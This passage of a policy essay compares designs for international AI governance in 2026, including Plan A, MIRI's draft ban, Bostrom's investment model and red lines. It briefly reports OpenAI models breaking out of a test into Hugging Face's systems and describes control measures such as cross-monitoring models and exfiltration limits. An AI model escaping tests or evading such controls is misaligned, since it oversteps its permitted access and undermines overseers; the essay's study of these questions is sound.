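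British Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that he wanted the G20 to adopt a compact on AI when Britain hosts the group's summit in Manchester in November 2027. Britain's AI Security Institute had written to him that it found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. International Business Times UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists his four safeguards, none of which limits how capable a system may be: human control of AI systems, openness from developers about risks and incidents, independent assessment, and public benefit.

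Even this much may be too ambitious. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, quotes an unnamed senior figure who wants something close to a "coalition of the willing". Politico's sources expected Burnham to start with private talks rather than make any substantial move when he takes over the G20 presidency from Trump in Miami in December.

### The companies

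A company that joined a single project would hand over its best people and methods and lose the profits it hoped to make from its next model. Brundage thinks companies could still join for several reasons. Pooling would let the industry's best security engineers work where the danger is greatest, whereas the best one now protects a single developer's models, which may not be the most capable. Companies may also fear that a serious accident would lead governments to nationalise them or regulate them out of existence, and might prefer a project they had helped to design. Chip makers and data centre builders would gain a large new customer, and some executives would think joining was right.

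He proposes starting in small steps. One company commits 1% of its compute to the joint effort, a second matches it, the first goes to 3%, and so on, so that nobody takes a large risk on trust. He would combine this with an assurance contract, under which promises become binding only once enough parties have signed.

The size of the steps matters more than his sketch suggests. If each company tripled its share at each step, it would go from 1% to 3%, 9%, 27% and then 81%. The last step would put more than half its computing power at risk before its rival had matched it. Steps of three percentage points would avoid that but take about 33 rounds, or nearly three years at one a month.

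Companies would also need legal protection. Brundage suspects that the US government would have to give special permission, because antitrust law has no exception for safety. The question had become practical by November 2026, when *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) offered advice to laboratories that might agree on safety measures with competitors.

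Leading executives' statements in 2026 fell well short of Brundage's plan. At Davos in January, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every other major company agreed. "I think so," he replied, according to a transcript in New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), taken from Robert Wright's newsletter. He said he had long imagined an international equivalent of CERN in which the best researchers would take the final steps to AGI together. He also said that a pause would be no use unless the whole world agreed on at least some minimum standards, and that international cooperation was "a little bit tricky at the moment". Assurance contracts are designed to collect conditional promises like his, but nobody has drawn one up for this purpose.

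In July, Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed a US-led body that would set standards, assess risks, and give countries and companies that followed the rules access to the technology (SiliconANGLE, *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards*, 2026). Forethought's plan also rewards good conduct with access, but under Altman's proposal, companies would stay separate and keep developing AI. He cited the IAEA as a model, but left open how the forum would find out what happens inside a data centre.

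Later that month, after the disclosure that OpenAI's models had broken out of a test and into the systems of the company Hugging Face, more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, a policy specialist who had spoken to many of them, said they wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself.

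Amodei went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies had to improve their models more slowly. He has also argued that refusing to build AI could leave it to authoritarian powers, which is a reason against any halt that China does not join.

In November, Anthropic's CEO published a sequel. The Japanese report *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (Mynavi News, 2026) says he considers a halt both hard to achieve and undesirable. Anthropic moved the start of its next model's main training run from November to January 2027, and he proposed five principles for legislation. One would make developers wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. Another would let officials block the training or use of any model that reached a certain level of ability without matching safeguards. This blocking power comes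 closer to a capability ceiling than anything else the head of a major company proposed that year, but it would bind only developers under one country's law, and they could pass the level once their safeguards were good enough.

### How far governments got in 2026

Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, met three times in 2026. After the second meeting, in Washington in September, the White House announced a regular US–China dialogue on AI and a channel for the two countries to warn each other about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, noted that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. In mid-November the channel was still not operational,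 and officials were relying on direct contact between senior people.

The White House also said that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", or SI, the term Trump prefers. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) confirms that this meant all of artificial intelligence. American documents now use SI even for chatbots, which is not what safety researchers mean by superintelligence. A ban on "super intelligence" written for Washington to sign would have to define the term, or it could cover either almost every AI system or none that yet exists.

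The third meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, produced an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. The only detailed account came from Bessent in a television interview, and no written statement mentioned the understanding. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would check it. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports Bessent's statement that it would not affect the competition for AI supremacy. Three days before the meeting, the United States tightened its limits on China's access to AI chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent abroad.

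Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Both governments can therefore say they want human control while disagreeing about everything a ceiling would require.

A shared laboratory that enforced a ceiling would need a limit, some means of checking it across borders, a ban on outside training, and joint development. Set against those requirements, the year's statements and agreements look like this:

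| Statement or agreement | Limit on AI development | Checks across borders | Outside ban | Joint development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis at Davos, January | A pause, if everyone agreed | Not specified | No | Yes, for the final steps to AGI |
| Altman's forum, July | Standards, no ceiling | Expert assessment, enforcement open | No | No |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July | Tools for a possible later slowdown | Tools only | No | No |
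| US–China dialogue, September | None | Incident warnings, not yet working in mid-November | No | No |
| San Francisco Declaration, November | None | None on AI development | No | No |
| Shenzhen understanding, November | None, only human involvement in military decisions | None announced | No | No |
| Amodei's principles, November | Conditional, in national law | None, but evaluators inside companies | No | No |
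| Burnham's compact, proposed for 2027 | None | Independent assessment | No | No |

Joint development comes up only in a company executive's answer to a hypothetical question. No government proposed banning AI development outside a joint project. The agreements between governments cover warnings, supply chains and weapons, and all of them could succeed fully while the most capable models kept improving.

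### How long a joint laboratory takes

Even willing governments take years to found a shared laboratory. The physicist Louis de Broglie proposed a joint European laboratory in December 1949, and the convention that created CERN came into force almost five years later. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev proposed an international fusion reactor to Ronald Reagan in November 1985, and the ITER agreement came into force nearly 22 years later.

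| Step | CERN | ITER |
|---|---|---|
| First proposal | December 1949 | November 1985 |
| Founding agreement signed | July 1953 | November 2006 |
| Agreement in force | September 1954 | October 2007 |
| First machine working | 1957 | Planned for 2034 |
| From proposal to working machine | About 8 years | About 49 years |

CERN is the more encouraging case, but even its timeline would be too slow. In the time it took to legally establish CERN, AI would advance by about two and a half times the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5, at the pace that Ho, Denain and colleagues measured. If governments opened talks to hold AI at its present level, companies would pass that level long before the treaty was signed.

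An AI project could skip much of the construction, because the data centres already exist. Its founders would still need to agree on terms, which took most of CERN's first five years and most of ITER's first two decades. Intelsat agreed on interim terms in about two years and launched its first satellite the following spring, but its members were a small group of allies who put off the hard questions. MacAskill wants a small founding group partly because it could agree faster.

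ITER was slower partly because its founders included rivals. The United States left the project in 1999 and returned in 2003. ITER survived that absence, but a capability ceiling could not survive a leading member leaving for four years.

Governments could deal with the delay by agreeing to freeze development temporarily while they negotiate. They would have to do this before settling who would control the laboratory or share in its results, and any government that liked the freeze would have a reason to prolong the talks.

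### Accepting the danger and still refusing

In July 2026, Dave Friedman criticized Plan A, the proposed US–China agreement, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. He argues that its designers mistake disagreement for ignorance and wrongly assume governments will cooperate once they understand the risk. Chinese leaders might understand the danger and still prefer a weaker AI industry of their own to a stronger international one that exposed their research, limited their military and weakened the Party's control.

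He thinks that verification cannot fix this, because the two governments disagree about how to divide the gains. Washington would not accept a deal that gave China access to American methods and time to catch up, and Beijing would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment. Inspectors could tell each side whether the other was keeping its promises, but that would not make the promises worth keeping as technology and leaders changed.

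A simple calculation shows how a government could accept the risk and still refuse. Suppose it puts the chance of catastrophe at p if the race goes on and q if it joins the project, and counts a catastrophe as worth nothing. Let s be the value it puts on its position outside the project and b the value of its position inside. It should join if

(1 − q) × b > (1 − p) × s, that is, if b / s > (1 − p) / (1 − q).

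A government that believed the race had a 20% chance of ending in disaster, and the joint project a 5% chance, should still stay out if joining meant giving up more than about 16% of what it hoped to get by going alone.

Both rivals have to pass this test at once, which is harder if each expects to win. Suppose the United States expects to end up with 70% of the world's power in a race and China expects 50%, which adds up to 120%. At the risks above, the United States would want at least 59% inside the project and China at least 42%. Those shares add up to 101%, so no division would satisfy both, even though both took the danger seriously. The numbers are invented, and real leaders care about more than relative power, but Friedman's objection has this structure.

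Friedman also doubts that either government could carry out such a deal. An American president can't order private laboratories into an international regime, because Congress controls the money, the courts protect property and the Senate must approve formal treaties. China can direct its companies and build quickly, but it is badly suited to independent audits and honest disclosure about military projects. In his view, Plan A requires each country to acquire the other's strengths. The plan also calls for going from immature prototypes to inspecting nearly all the world's AI compute in about three years, although much of the necessary equipment does not exist yet.

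The plan's contributors also doubt that it will happen. According to Friedman, their individual estimates of the chance range from 3% to 15%, and their analysis gives a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be badly damaged within ten years. If the second figure assumes that the agreement has been signed, the chance that governments adopt it and it lasts a decade without serious damage is between about 1.6% and 8%.

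Friedman's objection applies even more strongly to a single laboratory. Plan A would leave the companies separate, while a shared laboratory would put American and Chinese researchers in the same organisation and pool their methods, the concession he thinks Washington would be least able to accept.

### What a crisis could change

MacAskill agrees that much of his list looks politically impossible now, but he argues that a single event could suddenly shift opinion and make a project likely, and that governments in a hurry will use whatever plan exists. If American leaders think AI will matter about as much as electricity did, he expects them to judge a project mainly by what they would have to give up. If they come to expect AI to improve itself explosively, he expects them to accept much larger sacrifices, and other countries to make threats they would not consider making today. He thinks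 the first situation is more likely.

In the calculation above, a crisis would raise p, each government's estimate of the chance that a race ends in disaster. If both estimates rose from 20% to 50%, with the project's risk still at 5% and both countries' ambitions unchanged, the United States would settle for 37% of the total and China for 26%. That would leave more than a third to bargain over.

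The events of 2026 give this reply some support. In January, Hassabis was discussing a pause as a hypothetical. By the end of November, the head of a leading company had delayed a training run and asked for laws to slow the industry. Burnham had also called it "unbelievable" how fast the issue had grown since he took office in July. The break-in at Hugging Face caused much of this change.

Governments moved much less, and not always towards cooperation. In June the US Commerce Department had responded to worries about two powerful Anthropic models by restricting foreign access to them, and the company withdrew both for several weeks as a result. The US government gave its instructions to the G20 after the Hugging Face break-in, and its new chip restrictions came after the September dialogue. A government alarmed by a technology can try to keep it from other countries, or build its own, as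 Stalin decided to do with the atomic bomb immediately after Hiroshima.

Whether an AI disaster led governments to join would depend largely on whom people blamed. If a model escaped from a laboratory and did great damage in several countries, leaders could treat it as a common problem. If a hostile government used AI to shut down a power grid, the victim would probably want stronger AI of its own. Bessent already argues that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against Chinese models used in cyberattacks. British officials said in November that attackers had used AI against the country's welfare ministry, but had not established who was responsible.

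Friedman would rather build up agreements gradually than wait for a shock. He would start with narrow obligations and concessions that either side could reverse, such as mutual notification of large data centres, limited access to declared civilian ones and shared tests for a few catastrophic abilities. Domestic laws would have to be strong enough to outlast a change of leader. Brundage's small steps are similarly gradual but lead to a merger. Either route would give inspectors practice and put working equipment in place, and governments would need both to set up a joint project quickly.

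## One laboratory compared with a joint regulator and with a ban alone

Governments with trusted inspectors and working monitoring equipment could choose not to build a joint laboratory. They could instead let several companies train under one shared ceiling, or ban frontier training with no licensed exceptions. A third proposal would leave development to companies and open their ownership to investors everywhere.

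### Plan A: one ceiling, many companies

The most detailed design for a joint regulator is Plan A, a year-by-year story running to 2040 that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo leads the group. Its launch announcement, *AI 2040*, describes the story as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, the United States and China agree to slow down, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They do this through slower research, more openness from AI companies, and a wider spread of power across companies and countries, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026).

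In *Executive summary*, the blogger hardlyworking1 describes the steps of Plan A. Each country declares its AI hardware, and then the whole world halts new training runs, probably by restricting data centres to running finished models. Companies start training again, under joint rules, only after long negotiations. During those negotiations, Plan A would work much like MIRI's ban.

In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview from July 2026, Kokotajlo describes the Consortium that runs the deal as a system in which each government regulates its own companies and every other member can check what those companies are doing. The deal would start with the United States and China and later take in every country that has a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain. Astral Codex Ten describes the remaining countries as observers with little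 real vote. In return for following the rules, they would get access to the models, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth.

Under a rule the plan calls total research transparency, companies would have to publish their research, so members could check each other. According to *Total research transparency would be nice*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, anyone could see the training code, model designs and results that a company's own researchers see, and could run the same experiments, including training the company's models further. Conversations with customers would stay private.

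Publication would also make every method available to a covert project. Plan A would limit the damage by steering companies towards getting most of their gains from more chips, which a covert project lacks, rather than from better algorithms. Companies would also have less reason to look for new algorithms if they could not keep them secret. In the comments on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, one of the plan's authors estimated that a covert project would have about a thirtieth of the computing power that the leading companies had before the deal, and about a 10% chance of reaching the level of top human experts undetected by 2040. The same author thought the deal itself was about five times as likely to collapse or badly degrade by then, so on these estimates political failure is a bigger threat to the ceiling than a covert project.

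From the early 2030s, both countries would raise the capability ceiling together, at the same rate. Existing companies would train up to it and sell the resulting models to everyone. In the mid-2030s they would pause at AI that matches top human experts but works faster and more cheaply, and use huge numbers of these systems to work on alignment. If alignment remained unsolved, the pause could continue indefinitely.

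During the pause, safety would rest mainly on control, which means preventing a model from doing harm even if it tries to. AI systems from other companies and countries would watch each model's actions. Data centres would limit outgoing data so tightly that copying a model's weights over the network would take decades, and guards would search people for USB drives. Life outside the data centres would still change a great deal. In the story, only 8% of Americans have paid jobs by 2036–37, and governments use tradable limits on compute to stop their economies from more than doubling in a year.

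Because companies would keep adding chips, a race that restarted after the deal collapsed would go faster than the race the deal had stopped. Kokotajlo expects the new race to have ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. If the world's stock kept growing 2.25-fold a year, the forecast rate used earlier to estimate hidden chips, the first tenfold increase would take less than three years. Plan A would therefore let each side destroy the other's new data centres if the deal failed, an arrangement it calls mutually assured compute destruction. Each country would either give its rival the kill switches or build the centres on foreign soil, where the rival could destroy them without starting a war. The United States might build in Mongolia, for example, and China in Canada.

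Kokotajlo's group expects the first monitoring hardware to cost single-digit billions of dollars and to add between 0.1% and 1% to the cost of each new data centre. One important device, the network tap, splits the light in a fibre-optic cable to give inspectors a copy of the traffic. Cankaya writes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that engineers still have to work out whether the weakened signal would need amplifying and whether factories could make enough taps in time. He recommends a first trial at a data centre that only runs finished models.

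Plan A estimates a 5–20% chance that its proposal, or something like it, will happen. This is slightly above the range Friedman quoted when he argued that governments would refuse the plan. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments accept it.

### Why Plan A keeps the companies

Kokotajlo wants to keep many companies mainly to prevent a concentration of power. He thinks it would be terrible if a few chief executives, or one president, controlled large numbers of AI systems as capable as the best human experts. Whoever controlled them could choose their values in private, and a slight bias in a popular chatbot could swing elections without anyone noticing. He expects that under a ceiling with published methods, other companies would catch up and AI would become a commodity. Customers could then switch supplier, and the public could check how each company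 had trained its models.

The group also expects several companies to be better than one laboratory at finding safe methods. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* says that regulators would ban only the most obviously dangerous research and leave each company to work out its own approach to alignment. It calls Plan A the "polycentric, competitive" version of AI governance. This works only because of the ceiling. Without it, a company that spent two years trying a safer method would lose its customers to one that had not.

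Séb Krier, a critic of the plan who worked for the UK government in 2018, objects that it moves power from companies to the state. Governments would get network taps and the ability to shut down most training. *Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A* answers that an American president can already commandeer a company under the Defense Production Act, or ruin its business with export controls, and that the taps would let the public and foreign governments see what the US government can already see. In the discussion of that response, a defender of the plan concedes that the plan involves governments in AI more than they are now.

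The details support some of Krier's worry. According to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a forum post that criticises the plan, up to 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide could serve customers without keeping any record of their requests. Another 100 million could offer a weaker, probabilistic privacy guarantee, and up to 100 billion would offer no such privacy. If companies filled all three allowances, about one chip in a million would be fully private, in a world where almost all business passed through AI. Kokotajlo replied that the plan would still work with a far larger private share, and without its ban on publishing advanced model weights.

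It is also uncertain whether many companies would survive. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* gives a probability of about 70% that the plan would produce many roughly equal AI systems. A commenter on the launch announcement doubts that any government convinced of the danger would leave superintelligence in private hands, and adds that voters might support a takeover of the AI companies. If the commenter is right, a joint regulator would end up supervising two national projects, and Plan A would differ less from a single project.

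Another objection, raised by a participant in the discussion of *Is it Actually a Deal?*, applies to almost every design. The participant argues that any plan to spread power has a similar version in which the people carrying it out keep that power, and that they will always prefer that version. A single project is more exposed to this than Plan A because fewer people would have to agree to the change. If one American or Chinese company tried to keep power for itself under Plan A, rivals at the same level could still sell their models to everyone else.

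### Bargaining in place of rules

*Is it Actually a Deal?* mainly complains that Plan A explains how governments would see one another's work and punish one another, but hardly says how they would settle a disagreement. In the plan's example, set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on models that keep learning while people use them. Chinese regulators think the method is safe, but American regulators find it alarming. The two presidents bargain, threaten and shout at each other until Xi agrees to a ban that also binds the United States. In general, members would ban whatever a majority considered unsafe, weighted by each country's bargaining strength.

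The critic answers that agreements exist to limit what countries can decide by strength alone, as the World Trade Organization's procedures for settling disputes are supposed to do. A government asked to put much of its economy within reach of a rival's kill switch would want to know what would happen before anyone used it. The critic also sees no reason to expect better judgement from countries with more bargaining strength. In the story, the Consortium chooses well each time, pausing at the right level and keeping publicly available models bad at AI research, but nothing in the procedure makes those choices likely.

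Kokotajlo replied that his group had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better structure. He still thinks that openness plus the threat of destruction improves on the present. In a remark reproduced in the LessWrong copy of the critique, he also argues that a consortium of several governments, some of them real democracies, is much less bad than one global dictator. The critic doubts that smaller democracies would have much say, because China would refuse to be outvoted.

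A single project would face the same problem of judgement, since weighted voting also gives stronger countries more say. But it would need written rules before it could open, because somebody has to approve its budget and its next training run. This is a modest advantage, and governments could adopt such rules without building the laboratory.

If the two countries deadlock, a ceiling that both must consent to raise stays in place, but in the 2031 example the new method also stays legal. Members could prevent this by forbidding new training methods until both sides approve them, as MIRI's draft does for medium-sized runs. This would slow useful research, but it would protect the ceiling from the kind of quarrel expected under the plan.

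The critic's point about the kill switches is harder to answer. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect incoming missiles. No instrument can detect that an AI project has become dangerous, so a president would have to rely on experts who disagree. A country whose economy depended less on AI chips might also use the kill switches to weaken its rival, and a cautious government would consider this before signing.

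### Stopping without a frontier laboratory

MIRI's draft treaty would not license any frontier developers. Inspectors would still have to find chips and monitor medium-sized training runs, but they would have no frontier laboratory to inspect, and no organisation would hold models much stronger than those sold to the public.

Kokotajlo's group also describes a shutdown, which it calls Plan S. In replies to readers, one member of the group called it a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A" (AI Futures Project). The group prefers Plan A mainly because agreements tend to decay. One reader argued that a long halt would be worthwhile if people used it to raise human intelligence, for instance through genetics, and so improved their chances of solving alignment. Kokotajlo replied that doing this for most people would take at least 30 years. It can therefore be reasonable to prefer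 the shutdown if one expects an agreement to last two generations, but probably not if one expects it to last ten years.

A frozen frontier also changes what a cheat could gain. Suppose a covert project has a thirtieth of the compute that the leading companies had before the deal. If training methods improve threefold a year, it could match those companies' old models in

ln 30 / ln 3 ≈ 3.1 years,

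or 1.9 years if they improve sixfold. Under a ban, it would then be level with the best AI anyone could use, and its next model would be the strongest in the world. Under Plan A, it would still be behind legal companies that had kept adding chips.

MIRI's ban on efficiency research is meant to delay that moment. If the ban cut the yearly efficiency gain to 1.5-fold, as in the earlier example, the covert project would need 8.4 years. A ban alone therefore relies more on controlling research than a joint regulator or a single project does.

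### Spreading the ownership

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, describes a model in which one or more existing companies would develop AGI under the laws of a host country, probably the United States. People and governments anywhere could buy shares, and the host country would limit its own power to seize the company as much as it could. Bostrom describes the present situation as an imperfect version of this model, and says he does not have a very strong conviction in its favour.

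He expects that a foreign government, or a rich family close to it, would have something to lose from sabotage and a little less reason to race if it owned part of the leading company. He also thinks property law, which courts already know how to apply, may be more reliable than rules invented for a new international body. In his illustration, any one country could own up to perhaps 20% of the company.

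To test fairness, Bostrom compares Gini coefficients, which run from 0, when everyone owns the same amount, to 1, when one person owns everything. He gets about 0.96 for a project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else, and 0.90–0.92 for world share ownership. The comparison counts against a purely American project but not against a laboratory owned by many governments, which could easily spread ownership more evenly than the stock market does.

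A company can also be widely owned without being widely controlled. Bostrom suggests several types of share, with one, ten or 1,000 votes each, and says the numbers are only illustrative. If 1% of the shares carried 1,000 votes each and the rest carried one, the holders of that 1%, who could be the company's founders, would have 91% of the votes.

The basic model does not include a capability ceiling. The host government could stop further development until the company met a safety standard, but that would be a national rule. Bostrom adds that the host could license a single company and press other countries to ban competitors, which would produce a single project with private shareholders. He takes no position on whether one company or several would be better.

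He also makes a serious argument against joint laboratories. A "CERN for AGI" would need an outside ban, and he asks why states ready to give up their own projects would not do so for a company in which they could all invest. The company could start at once, without treaty negotiations or public money, and would avoid the security risk of employing staff from nearly 200 countries. He concedes that China might close its projects for an intergovernmental one but not for an American company. Since a ceiling needs China's participation, that exception may matter more than the rest of the argument.

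Another difficulty is that shareholders would have reason to want the ceiling raised. Under this model, investors back the project because they are promised a share of enormous gains, which a ceiling would reduce. Bostrom thinks, however, that shareholders would also care how the technology changed the world they live in.

Bostrom's technical safeguard also has a different purpose from Forethought's off-switches, because it is meant to protect investors from a hostile government. Each of several countries would hold a key and regularly send signed messages to the company's data centres, which would run only while enough messages arrived. In one of his examples, two thirds of the countries would have to withhold their messages to stop the machines, which means six countries out of nine. If each country had a 50% chance of acting on a real breach, as in the earlier illustration, at least six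 would act only about 25% of the time. A high threshold makes sense for protecting investors, but it would have to be low to enforce a capability ceiling.

### Red lines first, inspectors second

The LessWrong author who called a CERN for AI a distraction would start with binding red lines, meaning things no developer may do or no system may be able to do, and then create an inspection body modelled on the IAEA. The author argues that a laboratory trying to catch up with the leading companies is politically realistic but would do little for safety, while a pause combined with a merger of all the companies would help but is unrealistic. The author thinks merging the companies would be far harder than founding a new institution, partly because of their chief executives' egos.

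Work on red lines has already begun. In Seoul, companies committed to defining the levels of risk they would consider intolerable, though each company defines its own. China's Premier, Li Qiang, has spoken of a red line that AI development must not cross. In June 2026, Trump signed an executive order directing the National Security Agency to define a threshold for dangerous hacking ability. The author's preferred order also has precedents. The EU passed its AI Act before it had defined every technical threshold and set up its AI Office afterwards, and governments agreed a general convention on the ozone layer before the Montreal Protocol's detailed controls.

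These steps are easier than founding a laboratory, but they fall far short of a ceiling. The American hacking threshold is classified and belongs to one government, so China could not use it to check anything. The United States has also opposed new international bodies for overseeing AI, and the proposed inspection body would be one. The dilemma therefore applies to that body too, though less severely, because governments could set it up without taking anything from the companies.

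If red lines covered enough abilities, such as hacking, manipulating people and automating AI research, they would form a ceiling, and the body enforcing them would be a joint regulator. The main difference is that Plan A needs a comprehensive agreement before training can resume, while red lines could start with one ability that both governments already fear.

### The four designs side by side

In the comparison below, Plan A and the inspection body count as forms of joint regulator. MIRI's draft represents the ban alone, and Bostrom's basic model represents the investment design. Most entries assume that each design works roughly as its supporters intend.

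| Test | Single project | Joint regulator | Ban alone | Investment model | What the rating rests on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work needed outside | Find and watch nearly all AI chips | The same | The same, plus broad limits on research | None without a ceiling, the same with one | Arithmetic on chip stocks |
| Ease of internal checking | Medium. One organisation, few independent experts | Medium. Several companies, open research | Easiest. No frontier laboratory to check | Hardest. Mostly up to the host government | Argument, some experience from nuclear inspection |
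| Incentive to cheat | Low for members that can use its models, high for others | Lower while legal companies keep improving | High. A successful cheat soon leads the world | High for rivals, slightly lower if they own shares | Argument, and estimates by Plan A's authors |
| Effect of one failure | Largest. Best model and best methods together | One company's model, but a failed deal leaves more chips | Smallest theft. No secret stronger model exists | Depends on the number of companies | Argument and invented probabilities |
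| Concentration of power | Highest | Spread among companies, but governments see more | Lowest gap between insiders and the public | Host government and holders of voting shares | Argument, some evidence on voting |
| Pace of safety research | Strong models, fewer approaches | Probably fastest | Slowest on strong systems | Many approaches, but perhaps little time | Argument |

The first row has the strongest support, because most of the world's chips would stay outside the licensed sites no matter who did the training. Choosing a single project would therefore not save a government much enforcement work.

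Experience with nuclear inspection gives some support to the ratings for internal checking, but nobody has inspected a frontier AI laboratory to enforce a capability ceiling. The escapes of 2026 suggest that a laboratory's own records would be unreliable under any design that includes a laboratory.

The ratings for cheating rest on weaker evidence. The 10% estimate for a covert project under Plan A comes from a model built by people who support the plan, and no comparable figure exists for a single project or a ban. The calculations with a thirtieth of the compute depend on algorithmic progress continuing at its past rate, although every design except Bostrom's is meant to slow or redirect that progress.

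The row on failures depends on which failure governments fear most. If they fear theft most, fewer sites may be better, as in the earlier breach calculation. If they fear a host country seizing the laboratory or a director ignoring the ceiling, several companies in different countries look better, because one failure leaves the others under control. If methods are published, there is also less to steal, which removes some of the advantage of fewer sites.

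The ratings in the last two rows are based almost entirely on reasoning rather than evidence. The voting rules of Intelsat and the IMF do not show whether competition between companies would restrain an AI project. No one has measured whether several laboratories solve safety problems faster than one, though the MAGIC and Plan A proposals both predict that they would. A ban's low rating depends on how much of the alignment problem researchers can solve using existing models, which is a technical question that the choice of institution does not settle.

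Governments could also adopt several of these designs in turn. Plan A begins with a halt, and MIRI's draft may end with a joint project. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, since much Chinese progress follows American progress. Chip registers, inspectors and a list of forbidden abilities would serve a ban, a joint regulator or a single project equally well. Governments could build those first and decide about a laboratory once they knew whether the inspections worked.
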